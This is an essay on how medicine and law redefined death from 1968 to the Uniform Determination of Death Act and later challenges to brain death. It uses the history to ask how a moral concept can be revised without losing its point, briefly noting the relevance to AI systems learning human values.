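# How medicine and law redefined death, personhood and disease, and what this suggests about human values under better knowledge

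## How a moral concept can be revised, and how to tell whether its point survived

Since 1968 doctors, legislators and judges have changed the rules for deciding who is dead, when a fetus or an embryo counts as a person, and which conditions are diseases. Often the change followed new technology or knowledge, such as a machine that kept a body working in a state nobody had seen before, or a test that detected an illness years before the patient felt anything. Someone then had to decide whether a word such as "dead" or "disease" still applied, and that decision determined which moral and legal duties other people owed to the patient, the fetus or the body.

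Death shows the difficulty. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person's heart could hardly keep beating after the brain had stopped working, because severe brain damage stopped the breathing and then the heartbeat. A stopped heart also soon starved the brain of oxygen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* explains, physicians could therefore declare death after some minutes without response, breath or pulse. They had no reason to ask which of these losses was the death. In the 1950s, mechanical ventilation, which pumps air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe, made it possible for someone with no brain function to have warm skin, a rising chest and a beating heart. The President's Council on Bioethics, an advisory body to the US president, later described such a body as "not lifeless" and left open whether it still functioned as an integrated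 whole.

Older usage did not settle whether this patient was dead. Bernat, Culver and Gert, in *Defining Death in Theory and Practice*, compared the situation with a puzzle from the philosopher William James. A hunter walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk always stands between them. Has the hunter gone around the squirrel? He has passed to the north, west, south and east of it, but he has never been behind it. Nobody had needed to choose between these two senses of "going around". "Dead" was similarly loose, because the people who had stopped breathing were the same people whose bodies had ceased to function as organisms. Neither sense of "going around" is more correct, but for death, Bernat, Culver and Gert thought the end of the organism as a whole was far closer to what people had always meant than the loss of breath and heartbeat.

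Much of the later argument starts from that last step. If the step is right, the ventilator exposed an imprecision in the old concept of death, and physicians could correct it without replacing the concept. Otherwise, someone made a choice and presented it as a discovery.

### Concept, criterion and test

*On the definition and criterion of death* (Bernat, Culver and Gert, 1981) draws a distinction that makes the dispute easier to follow. A concept is what a word means, a criterion is the general condition that shows the word applies, and a test is the procedure that checks the condition. The paper defines death as the permanent cessation of functioning of the organism as a whole, which allows some cells and tissues to outlive the person for a while. Its criterion is the total and irreversible loss of functioning of the whole brain. For patients on a ventilator, only fully validated tests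 of brain function are acceptable, but in most other cases a permanent loss of heartbeat and breathing is enough. The paper assigns the concept mainly to philosophers, the criterion to law and medicine together, and the tests to medicine alone.

Capron and Kass (1972), in *Statutory Definition of the Standards for Determining Human Death*, had earlier distinguished four levels: a basic concept, general physiological standards, operational criteria, and specific tests or procedures. They advised lawmakers to legislate only on the general physiological standards, because the other levels are either too general or too specific for a statute.

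The difference between a test for death and a criterion of death matters. Bernat and colleagues observed that anyone can tell that a person flattened by a steamroller is dead, but being flat is not a criterion of death, since almost no dead people are flat. A criterion has to hold in every case of death and in no other case. The permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and heartbeat fails this requirement, because a man in an iron lung with a pacemaker may have lost both and still be talking to his visitors.

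A new test for death may change only how doctors find out that someone has died, without changing what people owe one another. A new criterion is harder to judge, because it can serve the old concept or introduce another. *On the definition and criterion of death* presents the loss of the whole brain as the criterion that had been implicit all along. *Cerebral death*, a philosophical paper, defends a rival criterion that concerns only the parts of the brain responsible for a person's mental life. It also claims to keep the old concept and only update the criterion to fit new facts, but it takes that concept to be death as the loss of personhood. Both papers claim to keep the traditional concept, yet they disagree about who is dead, so such a claim is little evidence that the concept has survived. A patient in a permanent vegetative state, who breathes unaided but has lost consciousness for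 good, is alive on the whole-brain criterion and dead on the cerebral one.

Medicine also cannot settle which concept of death to use by examining patients more closely. Choosing a concept means deciding which loss counts as the end of a human being. *Death, Definition and Determination of*, an encyclopedia article on the philosophical and theological side of the debate, treats this as a choice that draws on religious, cultural and philosophical beliefs. The article points out that the Harvard Medical School committee that proposed brain death in 1968 offered a criterion and tests but did not say what human death is. Some philosophers doubt that death has a unified definition. Bernat himself reports Winston Chiong's view that it has none, although Chiong still found the whole-brain criterion the most coherent one.

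### The moral point of "dead"

People usually ask whether someone is dead because the answer affects what they should do. The American bioethicist Robert Veatch drew attention to what may be called death behaviours, the things that people begin or stop doing once someone has died. Doctors stop treatment, the family buries the body and mourns, and the heirs inherit. These consequences make up the moral point of the concept, because people use it to decide what they owe, may do or must not do. A revision can change either the physiological criteria for death or these consequences, and leave the other as it was.

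Transplantation gave the definition of death another consequence. Under the dead donor rule, surgeons may take vital organs only from people who are already dead, and taking the organs must not cause the death. Around 1968, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a surgeon who removed the heart of a hopelessly unconscious patient risked a homicide charge, but after a valid declaration of death the same operation is a donation.

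When all the signs of death came within minutes of each other, the duties that depend on them could change together too. Ventilators separated the signs, which raised the question of whether the duties must still change together. Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody argued in 1993 that they need not, and that society could draw different lines for different purposes, such as organ donation and life insurance. On this view, death is a gradual process, and some patients are neither fully alive nor fully dead. Opponents reply that a gradual process does not require several lines, and that calling a grandmother partly dead would confuse everybody. A defender of several lines could reserve the word "dead" for the end of the process and permit organ removal earlier, but this gives up the dead donor rule. The proposal shows how closely the permission to take organs is tied to the ordinary word "dead", and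 why people have put much more effort into defining death than into reconsidering the rule.

### Repairing a concept or reusing its name

Philosophers of technology have tried to describe in general terms how a device such as the ventilator affects concepts. Hopster (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, distinguishes three kinds of disruption. In a conceptual gap, people lack any concept for describing or judging the new thing. If an artificial womb ever carries a fetus to term, for example, "birth" will not quite fit the moment when someone takes the baby out, since a birth involves two living beings. In an overlap, more than one existing concept seems to apply, and nobody is sure which is right. In a misalignment, which is less noticeable, people apply a concept without hesitation, but their use of it does not express the values they would want it to express on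 reflection. Hopster's example is the idea of a democratic public. Social media give citizens and non-citizens the same access to the debates that shape a country's political agenda, so the people who take part in those debates are no longer the same group as the people who are supposed to govern themselves.

The ventilated patient can fit more than one of these descriptions. One observer sees a gap, because no word existed for a body in this state, and another sees an overlap, because "alive" suits the heartbeat and "dead" suits the brain. Hopster concedes that people will contest such labels. For judging a revision, it matters most to distinguish misalignment from gaps and overlaps, because only gaps and overlaps cause visible confusion. Hospitals might declare deaths under a new criterion without any confusion, but the declarations may still permit things that the families would reject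 on reflection.

Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, argue that the aim of repairing a concept after such a disturbance is to preserve what a whole set of concepts does for its users, whether or not any single concept gets better. They call this adaptation, and they object to the usual view that deliberate changes to concepts aim at better concepts. They describe brain death in three stages. Before ventilators, "dead" and "alive" sorted patients well enough. After ventilators, doctors and families no longer knew what they owed to some patients, or whether switching off the machine would be killing. The new concept of brain death then restored clear guidance. They argue that this improved on the confusion, but not obviously on the time before ventilators, when nobody needed the concept.

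The view that the revision preserved a function fits the bedside problem well, but it explains less about where the new line fell. Lawmakers could also have restored clarity by ruling that a ventilated patient with a heartbeat is alive and stating separately when doctors may switch off the machine. That line would have been just as clear, but under the dead donor rule it would have made these patients' hearts unavailable for transplant. The explanation is therefore incomplete without saying which function the revision preserved and for whom.

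Van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters*, gives a different account of why brain death spread so quickly. He distinguishes generic concepts such as death, which serve many purposes in many settings and which no committee controls, from specific concepts, which specialists can design for a limited purpose. On his reading, the Harvard committee succeeded because it introduced a specific concept for comatose patients and left the general concept of death alone. People who took its report as a redefinition of death itself were less enthusiastic. The account is persuasive about hospital practice, but the two concepts cannot have been completely separate. A donor has to be dead, so "brain dead" helps a transplant surgeon only if it implies "dead" as homicide law uses the word.

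A word may also survive while its function changes. Veatch came to think this had happened to "dead". *Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation* quotes him as saying that, in organ donation, the word now means "having lost full moral standing as a member of the human community". Calling the donor dead then means that surgeons may take the organs without being guilty of murder, and has little to do with biology. *What We Argue About When We Argue About Death* (2024) recommends a moral definition of this kind. It argues that a pluralistic society should define death as the loss of a particularly important moral standing, because reasonable people differ about what kind of beings we are and so can't be expected to agree on a biological definition. Bernat and colleagues disagree, and appeal to ordinary speech. They argue that people mean the same thing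 when they say that Mr Jones died last night and that the dog died last week, so death has to be a biological matter that applies to both.

The appeal to how people ordinarily talk about dogs and neighbours does not show why they accept that a particular warm body is dead. The official reason is that the body has lost its integrated functioning, meaning that its organs no longer work together as one organism. *Death, Definition and Determination of* gives a reason to doubt that this persuades people. Nobody would declare a conscious patient dead who depended on the ventilator just as much. The article suggests that many people are convinced because the brain-dead patient will never be conscious again. If so, the public has accepted the whole-brain criterion for a reason that would also cover many vegetative patients, whom the law counts as alive.

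AI researchers have their own reason to study such revisions. An AI system may learn "dead", "person" or "harm" from human texts and judgements, along with the assumptions about the world that people made when they used these words. If the system later comes to describe the world in other categories, it may become unclear what a learned value applies to, much as it became unclear whether "alive" applied to some patients on ventilators. The system would then have to reinterpret the value in its new categories, and it could keep the word but lose the point. Medicine and law offer a few cases in which people have had to do something similar while others could watch and object.

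### Four questions to ask of a revision

To check whether a concept's moral point survived a revision, one can start by identifying who moved in or out of the category. This is often more informative than the stated definition. The whole-brain criterion moved one group, ventilated patients without any brain function, from doubtful to dead. A criterion based on lost personhood would also classify vegetative patients as dead, and Bernat and colleagues feared that, because personhood is vague, it might later be extended to severely demented patients.

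The next test is whether the same duties still follow from the word. If a declaration of brain death ends the duty to treat and starts mourning, burial and inheritance, the concept has kept its function. If in practice the declaration mainly permits organ removal, while the family and the nurses go on treating the body as a living patient, Veatch's suspicion becomes more plausible. The answer can differ from one duty to the next.

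When a definition changed, new facts and somebody's interests were usually both present. The ventilator had created a kind of patient that nobody foresaw when the earlier rules were made. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists among the motives for the 1968 redefinition of death the soaring cost of care, concern about treatment that did patients no good, and the new interest in transplanting hearts. Such interests do not make the new line wrong, but they raise the question whether the same people would have drawn it in the same place if nobody had wanted the organs. Interests can also influence the judgement that a particular person is dead. *Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation* reports that people's moral view of a transplant affects whether they judge the donor to be dead. The paper favours motivated reasoning as the explanation,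 in which people bend a factual judgement towards the conclusion they want. It also considers the possibility that people's concept of death is already partly moral, in which case they are making no mistake.

The final test is whether the people who have to live under the new rule accept it. Experts are poor judges of this. The presidential commission that drafted a model US statute on death in 1981 claimed that both the public and professionals agreed with its whole-brain view. But Bernat and colleagues, writing about the same report, held that most laypeople still took the permanent loss of heartbeat and breathing to be what determines death. Acceptance does not make a concept correct, and people may reject one because they misunderstand the facts. Acceptance still bears on the moral point, because people can learn what they owe from a word only if they believe it applies. Veatch and Ross,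 in *Defining Death*, propose that the law let individuals choose among the definitions that society accepts. The law could then count one of two patients in the same physical condition as dead and the other as alive.

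## The Harvard committee and the law that followed, 1968 to 1981

In 1959 two French physicians, Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, described patients on ventilators who had no reflexes and no detectable electrical activity in the brain. The physicians called this condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. Post-mortem examinations showed that large parts of the brain had died and begun to digest themselves. *Defining Death* (1981), a report Congress requested from the President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine, recounts this history.

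Such patients did not exist before ventilators. Grisez and Boyle's *Life and Death with Liberty and Justice* describes how the brain, lungs and heart used to fail in quick succession. A brain that receives no fresh blood loses consciousness within seconds and suffers irreversible damage within a few minutes. After fifteen or twenty minutes it can no longer signal the lungs to draw in air, and without oxygen the heart stops. A ventilator can interrupt this sequence because the heart produces its own beat and needs only oxygen to continue. Often the injured brain swells until the pressure inside the skull exceeds the blood pressure. Blood then stops entering the brain but still circulates through the rest of the body.

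Physicians had changed how they diagnosed death before. In the eighteenth century, stories of corpses reviving at funerals led Jean-Jacques Winslow to argue that only putrefaction proved death, and worried families could buy coffins with speaking tubes. The stethoscope later calmed most of this fear because a trained physician could use it to hear a faint heartbeat. It offered a new test for a criterion that nearly everyone accepted. In *coma dépassé*, everyone could tell that the heart was beating, but a better stethoscope could not settle whether the heartbeat still counted as a sign of life.

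That question became urgent in December 1967, when Christiaan Barnard performed the first transplant of a human heart, in Cape Town. In a 2018 Harvard Gazette interview, *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial*, Truog recalls the doubt that followed about whether donors were already dead when the surgeon took the heart or whether taking it killed them.

In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas heard a dispute about a married couple who had been in a car accident. The husband died at the scene, and the wife lay in a coma for seventeen days before she died. The petitioner argued that they had died at the same instant, because both had lost the power to will in the accident and neither had regained consciousness. The judges refused to hear medical evidence for this, holding it to be beyond serious dispute that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead." On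 that view, a surgeon who removed a heart from a breathing donor was removing it from a living person.

### The report of 1968

Early in 1968 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard Medical School, persuaded the dean to set up a committee on the problem. Its thirteen members were ten physicians, a lawyer, a historian of science and a theologian. This Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School published its conclusions in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968).

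The committee gave two reasons for needing a new criterion of death. The first was that resuscitation sometimes succeeded only in part, leaving a patient with a beating heart and an irreversibly damaged brain. These patients burdened their families and hospitals and occupied beds that other people needed. The second was that obsolete criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplantation.

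Most of the report is practical. The physician first checks that the patient is unaware of any outside stimulus or inner need, and doesn't groan, withdraw a limb or breathe faster even in response to intensely painful stimuli. Physicians then spend at least an hour watching for spontaneous movement or breathing. To test for breathing, they switch the ventilator off for three minutes and look for any effort to breathe. The patient's carbon dioxide level must be normal beforehand, because a rising level normally stimulates breathing.

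The patient must also have no reflexes. The pupils are wide and do not respond to a bright light. The eyes do not move when the physician turns the head or runs ice water into the ears, and the patient does not blink, swallow or yawn. Tapping the tendons usually has no effect. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head, should be flat for at least ten minutes. The committee advised also recording from the back of the hand, so that nobody would mistake stray signals in the room for brain activity. It regarded the EEG as confirmation and allowed physicians to do without it where no machine was available.

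Physicians had to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later and find no change. They also had to rule out a body temperature below 32.2 °C and drugs such as barbiturates, because either can shut down a brain that will later recover.

The Harvard criteria worked well for identifying patients who would never recover. By 1981, according to the President's Commission, nobody had found a patient who met them and then regained any brain function. The Commission mostly criticized the tests. Reflexes that run only through the spinal cord often persist or return after the brain has stopped functioning, and many patients' hearts stopped before the 24 hours had passed.

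The report is much weaker on why these patients were dead. The Harvard committee wrote that an organ that no longer functions, and cannot function again, is for practical purposes dead. But this is also true of kidneys, and a person whose kidneys have died can still be alive. The committee therefore needed to explain what a patient loses when her brain dies that makes her dead, and it offered only hints. It remarked that the absence of a heartbeat used to be an accurate enough criterion, because the brain always died within minutes. It also mentioned the "permanent loss of intellect" and the lack of any chance that the patient would regain consciousness. These remarks suggest that death is the end of mental life, but the criteria require much more than that, including the loss of breathing and of every brainstem reflex. The report's title is also odd, because it calls the condition a coma,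 and only a living person can be in a coma. Truog says in the Harvard Gazette interview that the committee was confident it could identify patients who would never wake up, but that it is not obvious why such patients are dead.

The committee set out a procedure rather than a concept of death. The physician in charge should consult at least one colleague, declare the patient dead, and only then switch off the ventilator. The family should know what is happening, but nobody should force them to make the decision. The committee said this order gave the staff more legal protection, because otherwise they would be switching off the ventilator of someone the law still counted as alive. It also thought no new statute was necessary, because American courts treated the time of death as a question of fact and relied on medical opinion. If physicians adopted the new criterion, the courts could follow.

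The argument is clever, but the committee was making a decision that it did not acknowledge. The Arkansas judges had relied on medical opinion because they believed it was settled, whereas the committee was proposing to change it. Its stated reasons were the need for hospital beds, the suffering of families and the supply of organs, none of which is a medical finding about whether a patient is alive. Yet it described the judgement that a patient met the new criteria as "solely a medical issue".

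### How much the need for organs mattered

To understand what the committee was trying to achieve, Giacomini (1997), in *A change of heart and a change of mind?*, studied its files along with conference proceedings, the medical literature and the media of the preceding decades. She found that transplantation interests were particularly influential in shaping the final criteria, and that kidney transplantation perhaps mattered more than the more famous heart operations. She also doubts that the ventilator and the EEG simply presented physicians with a new kind of body whose features they had to accept, because medical researchers argued throughout the 1960s about which signs belonged to the syndrome. If she is right, new technology made it necessary to decide how to define death but did not determine the definition.

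The committee's membership fits this account, since its thirteen members included Joseph Murray, who had performed the first successful kidney transplant in 1954. But the committee also advised that physicians who would take part in a later transplant should not declare the death. Giacomini reports a failed attempt to keep transplant surgeons involved in the diagnosis. The committee said it separated the roles to avoid "any appearance of self-interest", which shows at least that its members knew what people might suspect.

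The President's Commission later argued that the wish for organs could not fully explain the interest in diagnosing brain death. In its study of hospitals in large cities, physicians had declared 36 comatose patients dead on the basis of lost brain function, and only six of them became organ donors. Most declarations therefore had some other use, such as ending treatment, relieving the family and freeing an intensive care bed. But the figure comes from hospital practice around 1980, so it is weak evidence of what the Harvard committee wanted in 1968. The Commission also acknowledged that transplantation had given the subject "a new urgency" and had first moved legislators to act.

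The strict criteria are better evidence against the view that the committee simply wanted organs. A committee with no other aim would hardly have made physicians wait 24 hours, during which some hearts stop and organs deteriorate. It could also have tried to classify vegetative patients as dead, since they far outnumber patients with no brain function and often survive for years.

The committee could have said only that treatment could stop, but it chose to call these patients dead. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected to this early on. *Revising the Concept of Death Again*, an article in Humanum Review, reports that he saw nothing "ominous" in brain death if the term merely described the condition in which doctors could ethically withdraw a ventilator. He saw the danger in going further and declaring the patient dead, which made the body available for other people's purposes. The article,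 which is hostile to brain death, adds that Beecher repeatedly defended the redefinition as a way to save money and lives, and gave no biological reason why the patient was dead.

One of the committee's own sources, a 1957 address by Pope Pius XII, already offered an answer to the problem of burdensome treatment. The Pope said that physicians need not continue extraordinary treatment indefinitely in hopeless cases, and that it was not for the Church to determine the moment of death. Anyone who accepted this could switch off a living patient's ventilator without a new definition of death, but it gave no grounds for taking the patient's heart.

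Still, Jonas's objection is less decisive for 1968 than it looks now. American physicians could not rely on a court to share the Pope's view, and they feared prosecution for switching off a ventilator as well as for removing a heart. That changed in 1976, when the Supreme Court of New Jersey allowed the father of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state, to have her ventilator withdrawn. Nobody had to claim that she was dead. After that, organ removal was the clearest example of something physicians could do only if the patient was dead. The need for organs largely explains why the committee used the word "death", though it probably did not determine which signs the committee looked for at the bedside.

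### Statutes that made two kinds of death

The committee had hoped that the courts would adapt by themselves, but about two years later, in 1970, Kansas passed the first American statute on brain death. A physician in the legislature had proposed it, and it passed without much debate. The statute gave two definitions of death, one based on heartbeat and breathing and the other on brain function, and did not explain how they were connected. It also required physicians to pronounce death before removing any organ for transplantation. The President's Commission observed that readers could easily conclude that Kansas had one definition of death for most people and a more lenient one for organ donors.

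Capron and Kass wrote their 1972 article partly to correct this. In their model statute, a person is dead when breathing and circulation have irreversibly ceased. If artificial support makes this impossible to determine, the physician may rely on the irreversible loss of all brain functions. Using the brain standard only when the older signs are unavailable makes it easier to see the two standards as ways of recognising one event. Seven states adopted versions of the proposal.

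Other states followed other models. In 1975 the American Bar Association proposed a definition of death that mentioned only the brain, although most people die without anyone testing their brains. Illinois and Connecticut put their definitions in organ donation laws. In February 1981, physicians in Connecticut found that Melanie Bacchiochi had irreversibly lost all brain function. Her doctor would not remove the ventilator because the state's definition covered only transplantation, and a judge declined to extend it. If she had been a donor, a physician could have declared her dead the same day.

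Some defendants in murder trials argued that their victims had still been alive in hospital, and that doctors had killed them by withdrawing the ventilator. A Maryland jury could not reach a verdict because the wording of the state's statute was ambiguous. Because neighbouring states had different rules, a patient being moved by ambulance could in principle be legally alive in one state and legally dead in the next.

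### One phenomenon, two windows

The Commission worked with the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and the national body that drafts uniform state laws, and all three gave up their earlier proposals in favour of a common text, the Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA). Under the Act, a person is dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Physicians must judge either condition by accepted medical standards. The statute names no tests, so that physicians can improve them without a change in the law. A group of medical consultants published the tests separately, in *Guidelines for the Determination of Death* (1981).

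The President's Commission insisted that these were two ways of recognising a single phenomenon. On its account, an organism lives as long as its organs work together as a whole. The heart, lungs and brain matter most, because the permanent failure of any one of them soon stops the other two. Physicians used breathing and pulse as a "window" on this integrated functioning, but these signs were never life itself. A ventilator can hide the loss of integration by producing breath and pulse after it has gone, and tests of the brain then provide another window on the same event. The Commission could thus say that the law was changing the means of recognising death but not the concept.

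The Commission recognized the main objection to this. With intensive care, some patients without any brain function keep a constant temperature, digest, excrete and maintain their blood pressure, as living organisms do and corpses don't. So these patients may be dying rather than dead, with machines replacing the lower brain as a pump replaces the heart during surgery. The Commission replied that a ventilator replaces only the work of the chest muscles and diaphragm, and that no machine could replace the brainstem's many other functions. It also pointed to a thought experiment: if doctors stopped a decapitated body from bleeding and pumped air into its lungs, few people would call the result a living human being.

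The decapitation example may persuade for the wrong reason. On the Commission's theory, a headless body has lost its integration, but it has also lost any possibility of consciousness, so someone who agrees that it is dead may be responding to either loss. The reply about the brainstem depends on the fact that the other organs cannot go on working together for long without the brain. In support, the Commission observed that such bodies typically lasted no longer than several days, and in adults the heart usually stopped within two to ten days.

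Grisez and Boyle saw the new definition of death as a discovery and denied that it involved any choice. They held that whoever accepts the loss of the whole brain as death assents "to a theory which fits the facts". The Commission more candidly admitted that treating the brain as more central to life than the liver or the skin was arbitrary in the sense that it was a choice. It said there were good reasons for the choice, citing the brain's role as regulator and the immediate effect of its loss.

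The Commission refused to go further and adopt a higher-brain standard. Philosophers disagreed about what makes someone a person or keeps her the same person over time, and a standard based on either might count severely demented patients as dead. A higher-brain standard also implied that Quinlan could be buried, which the Commission would not accept. In 1981 she was still alive and breathing on her own, five years after doctors had withdrawn her ventilator.

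The official account rested on two theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls interdependence and neurocentrism. On the interdependence view, death occurs when the brain, heart and lungs stop working together, and the loss of any one of them can reveal it. On the neurocentric view, all death is brain death, and a stopped heart matters only because it shows that the brain has stopped or soon will. The Commission found the views complementary and thought the statute suited both.

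The two views differ over patients on machines. The Commission said that an iron lung restores the unity of a conscious polio patient's organism, whereas the same kind of device attached to a body without a functioning brain produces breathing only in an analogous sense. The difference between the two patients is the brain, so the Commission seems to rely on the neurocentric view in the hard cases, while the statute gives the heart and lungs equal standing with the brain.

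In *Defining Death Anew* (2025), her history of the statute, Anne Clinton treats this ambiguity as necessary for agreement. The drafters wanted every state to adopt the same text, so they avoided saying how the neurological and circulatory definitions are related. Clinton contrasts the UDDA with a model statute by Bernat and his collaborators, which was clearer about its philosophical commitments. Its single whole-brain criterion was simpler, but legislators adopting it would have had to declare that a heartbeat had only ever been a sign of life. The philosopher Daniel Wikler, who favoured a definition based on personal identity, gave the Commission the opposite advice at its hearings, saying that people might agree on a policy without agreeing on the concept of death.

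The policy suited people with incompatible concepts of death. Those who think death is the end of consciousness and those who think it is the end of the organism can both accept that a patient with no brain function is dead. Some opponents of abortion and euthanasia also supported brain-death statutes, because they expected a clear line between the living and the dead to reduce pressure to legalise euthanasia.

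Religious witnesses disagreed, and two rabbis from Yeshiva University read Jewish law in opposite ways. Moses Tendler accepted the complete loss of brain function as death, calling it "physiological decapitation", while J. David Bleich held that a person was alive as long as blood flowed, whatever kept it flowing. Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian, and Father Paul Quay, a Catholic, warned against treating a statute as an invitation to remove organs early. The Commission conceded that it could not fully reconcile its text with a view like Bleich's. It asked physicians to apply the law with sensitivity, but they would still declare a patient who held that view dead once all brain function was lost.

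### Brain death as a repair

One reason to call the revision a successful repair is that it changed little. In four of the hospitals that the President's Commission studied, physicians could have used brain criteria before the heart stopped in only about 8 per cent of deaths. Everyone the old signs had correctly identified as dead was still dead under the new law. For the remaining patients, people could no longer use the old concept to decide what to do, and the Bacchiochi case shows the problems that the lack of a general rule still caused in 1981. By then 27 states had a statute that recognised the loss of brain function, and Colorado and Idaho had adopted the UDDA.

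Under the statute, a single declaration of death would also settle homicide, inheritance, insurance, marriage and burial, and treatment would end as it does for any corpse. The Commission considered letting the law count someone as dead for one purpose and alive for another, but rejected the idea as confusing. A statute that mainly served transplantation would have looked like Connecticut's, so this is strong evidence that the moral point of "dead" survived in law.

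But the need for guidance did not by itself require the law to classify patients who had lost all brain function as dead. The Commission noted that lawmakers could define a separate status, other than death, if some special need arose. For organ donation, legislators would then have had to say publicly that surgeons could take vital organs from people who were not dead. The UDDA let them keep both the dead donor rule and the transplants, provided that the patients really were dead in the sense people had always meant.

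The 1981 argument depended mostly on that proviso, which rested on a claim about physiology. The commissioners assumed that the brain integrates the body, and that without it only a collection of organs remains, which machines can keep going for a few days. Grisez and Boyle had remarked that empirical inquiry, not philosophy, had to settle whether an organism on a ventilator had completely lost its brain function. But they left their conclusion less open to observation, writing that even if the remaining parts of such a body stayed in balance, it would be a mechanical system and no longer an organic one. The Commission's argument was easier to challenge because it relied on survival times, which physicians could check. *The Enigma of Brain Death* reports that biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis.

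## Bodies that kept functioning after brain death

In 1998 Alan Shewmon, a neurologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a survey of brain-dead patients whose hearts kept beating well beyond the two to ten days the President's Commission had expected. He had once defended brain death himself, and in the lecture *Determinación del momento de la muerte* he describes how he first gave up the idea that losing the cortex, on which awareness depends, amounts to death, and later the idea that losing the whole brain does.

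Nobody could test the Commission's expectation in a planned study. Researchers would have to keep many brain-dead bodies on full support for weeks, months or years. The neurologist Ronald Cranford, quoted by the President's Council on Bioethics in *Controversies in the Determination of Death* (2008), thought this morally indefensible, extremely expensive and legally prohibitive. Shewmon instead collected cases that others had documented, in which the body had lasted at least a week. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* reports 161 such cases. Of these, 67 lasted at least two weeks, 32 at least four weeks and 15 at least two months, and seven lasted more than six months. One member of the Council put the total at about 175.

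The patient who lasted longest had contracted meningitis at age four. He lived mostly at home, with a ventilator and tube feeding. He had lasted more than fourteen years when Shewmon published, and his heart stopped in 2004, about twenty years after the diagnosis. The autopsy found no identifiable nerve tissue inside his skull.

Shewmon also found that how long a body lasted depended on the patient's age, the cause of the brain damage and the state of the other organs. He concluded that the condition of the body as a whole affected survival more than the condition of the brain did. According to *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions*, the survival curve looked like that of terminally ill patients whom everyone regards as alive.

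Two neurologists, Eelco Wijdicks and James Bernat, replied that the cases were "anecdotes yearning for a denominator". Critics also suspected that doctors had misdiagnosed many of the patients, and the autopsy dispels that suspicion for only one of them. The missing denominator is a limitation that more cases would not remove. After diagnosing brain death, doctors usually take the organs or switch off the ventilator, and the heart stops either way, so no one learns how long most of these bodies could have lasted. Pregnant women are an exception, because doctors sometimes continue support for the sake of the fetus. The Council cites a 2003 survey of eleven such cases, in which support lasted between 36 hours and 107 days. The survey found no report of a failed attempt, although doctors may be less inclined to publish failures.

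The frequency of such cases, however, matters less to the 1981 argument than it seems to. A single well-diagnosed body whose organs work together for twenty years is a counterexample to the claim that organs cannot do so without a brain. Defenders could retreat to the claim that losing the brain nearly always stops the heart within days. But that would make the loss a fatal injury rather than death itself, since a person can still be alive after a fatal injury.

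As a second line of evidence, Shewmon listed what these bodies did in a 2001 paper. The liver, kidneys, glands and circulation kept blood chemistry in balance. The body cleared waste from its cells and managed its energy stores. It healed wounds and fought infections, sometimes with a fever. It maintained its temperature, though below normal and with the help of blankets. When surgeons cut into it without an anaesthetic to remove organs, its stress hormones and circulation responded in the usual way. Some women carried pregnancies, and some children grew in proportion and went through puberty. Shewmon claimed only that at least some brain-dead bodies did these things, and that the brain did not control these functions.

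Bernat, Culver and Gert wrote in 1981 that a ventilated patient with a destroyed brain was "merely a group of artificially maintained subsystems". Shewmon argued that integration comes from the body's parts acting on one another, and that the brain improves it but isn't its source. He compared brain-dead patients with people whose spinal cord has been severed high in the neck. Their brains have lost most of their control over the body below the injury, yet their bodies stay integrated and they are awake. The philosopher Alfonso Gómez-Lobo, a member of the Council, added that an early embryo is already an integrated organism before it has a brain.

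Some defenders of the old account reply that healing, digestion and other such functions are not truly integrative, since a subsystem could carry out each one. This is more plausible for a healing cut than for a child's proportional growth, which requires coordination among many tissues. The Council dropped the claim that the brain integrates the body in its defence of brain death.

### The hypothalamus and the word "all"

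Long survival after brain death is rare, but another discrepancy affects a large share of patients declared brain-dead. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, helps regulate several hormones, including vasopressin, which makes the kidneys retain water. Without vasopressin, a patient passes large amounts of dilute urine, a condition called diabetes insipidus. Neurologists have noticed for years that many brain-dead patients do not develop it.

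Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, explains that when pressure inside the skull shuts off the brain's blood supply, the hypothalamus and neighbouring pituitary gland may still receive blood from vessels that run mostly outside the skull. He reports that up to half of patients who meet the American medical criteria for brain death keep enough hypothalamic function to prevent diabetes insipidus. Shewmon and the ethicist Franklin Miller, in the Hastings Center's *Revising the Legal Standard for Determining Death*, also put the share at about half.

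The Uniform Determination of Death Act requires the loss of all functions of the entire brain. The bedside tests check responsiveness, reflexes and breathing, but not hormone regulation. In many patients whom doctors declare dead using these tests, the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, still helps regulate the body's water. If that counts as a function, these patients do not meet the statute's definition.

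One reply relies on a distinction that the President's Commission drew in 1981 between function and mere activity. The Commission wrote that cells may go on producing electrical signals or chemicals after an organ has failed, but that this activity contributes nothing to the organism as a whole unless something organises and directs it. However, vasopressin release in these patients is organised. The hypothalamus adjusts it, and the whole body benefits. Bernat draws the distinction differently, counting as functions only what a doctor can observe in a neurological examination, such as breathing, movement and reflexes. This excludes the hypothalamus, but it makes what counts as a function depend on how neurologists examine people. Bernat himself calls the hormone release a preserved brain function and accepts that these patients do not satisfy the wording of the Act.

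Another reply is that only critical functions count. Bernat had proposed defining death as the permanent loss of the functions an organism needs for its life, health and unity, and he did not include those of the hypothalamus. The philosopher Michael Nair-Collins objected that the sole purpose of this change was to protect brain death from evidence against it. The ethics committee of the American Academy of Neurology simply declared the remaining hormone release inconsequential. When three scholars proposed writing that exception into law, 107 experts signed a statement against their draft. According to Shewmon and Miller, the signers disagreed about what death is but agreed that the draft would arbitrarily declare some signs of life irrelevant.

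### How Britain and the American neurologists word it

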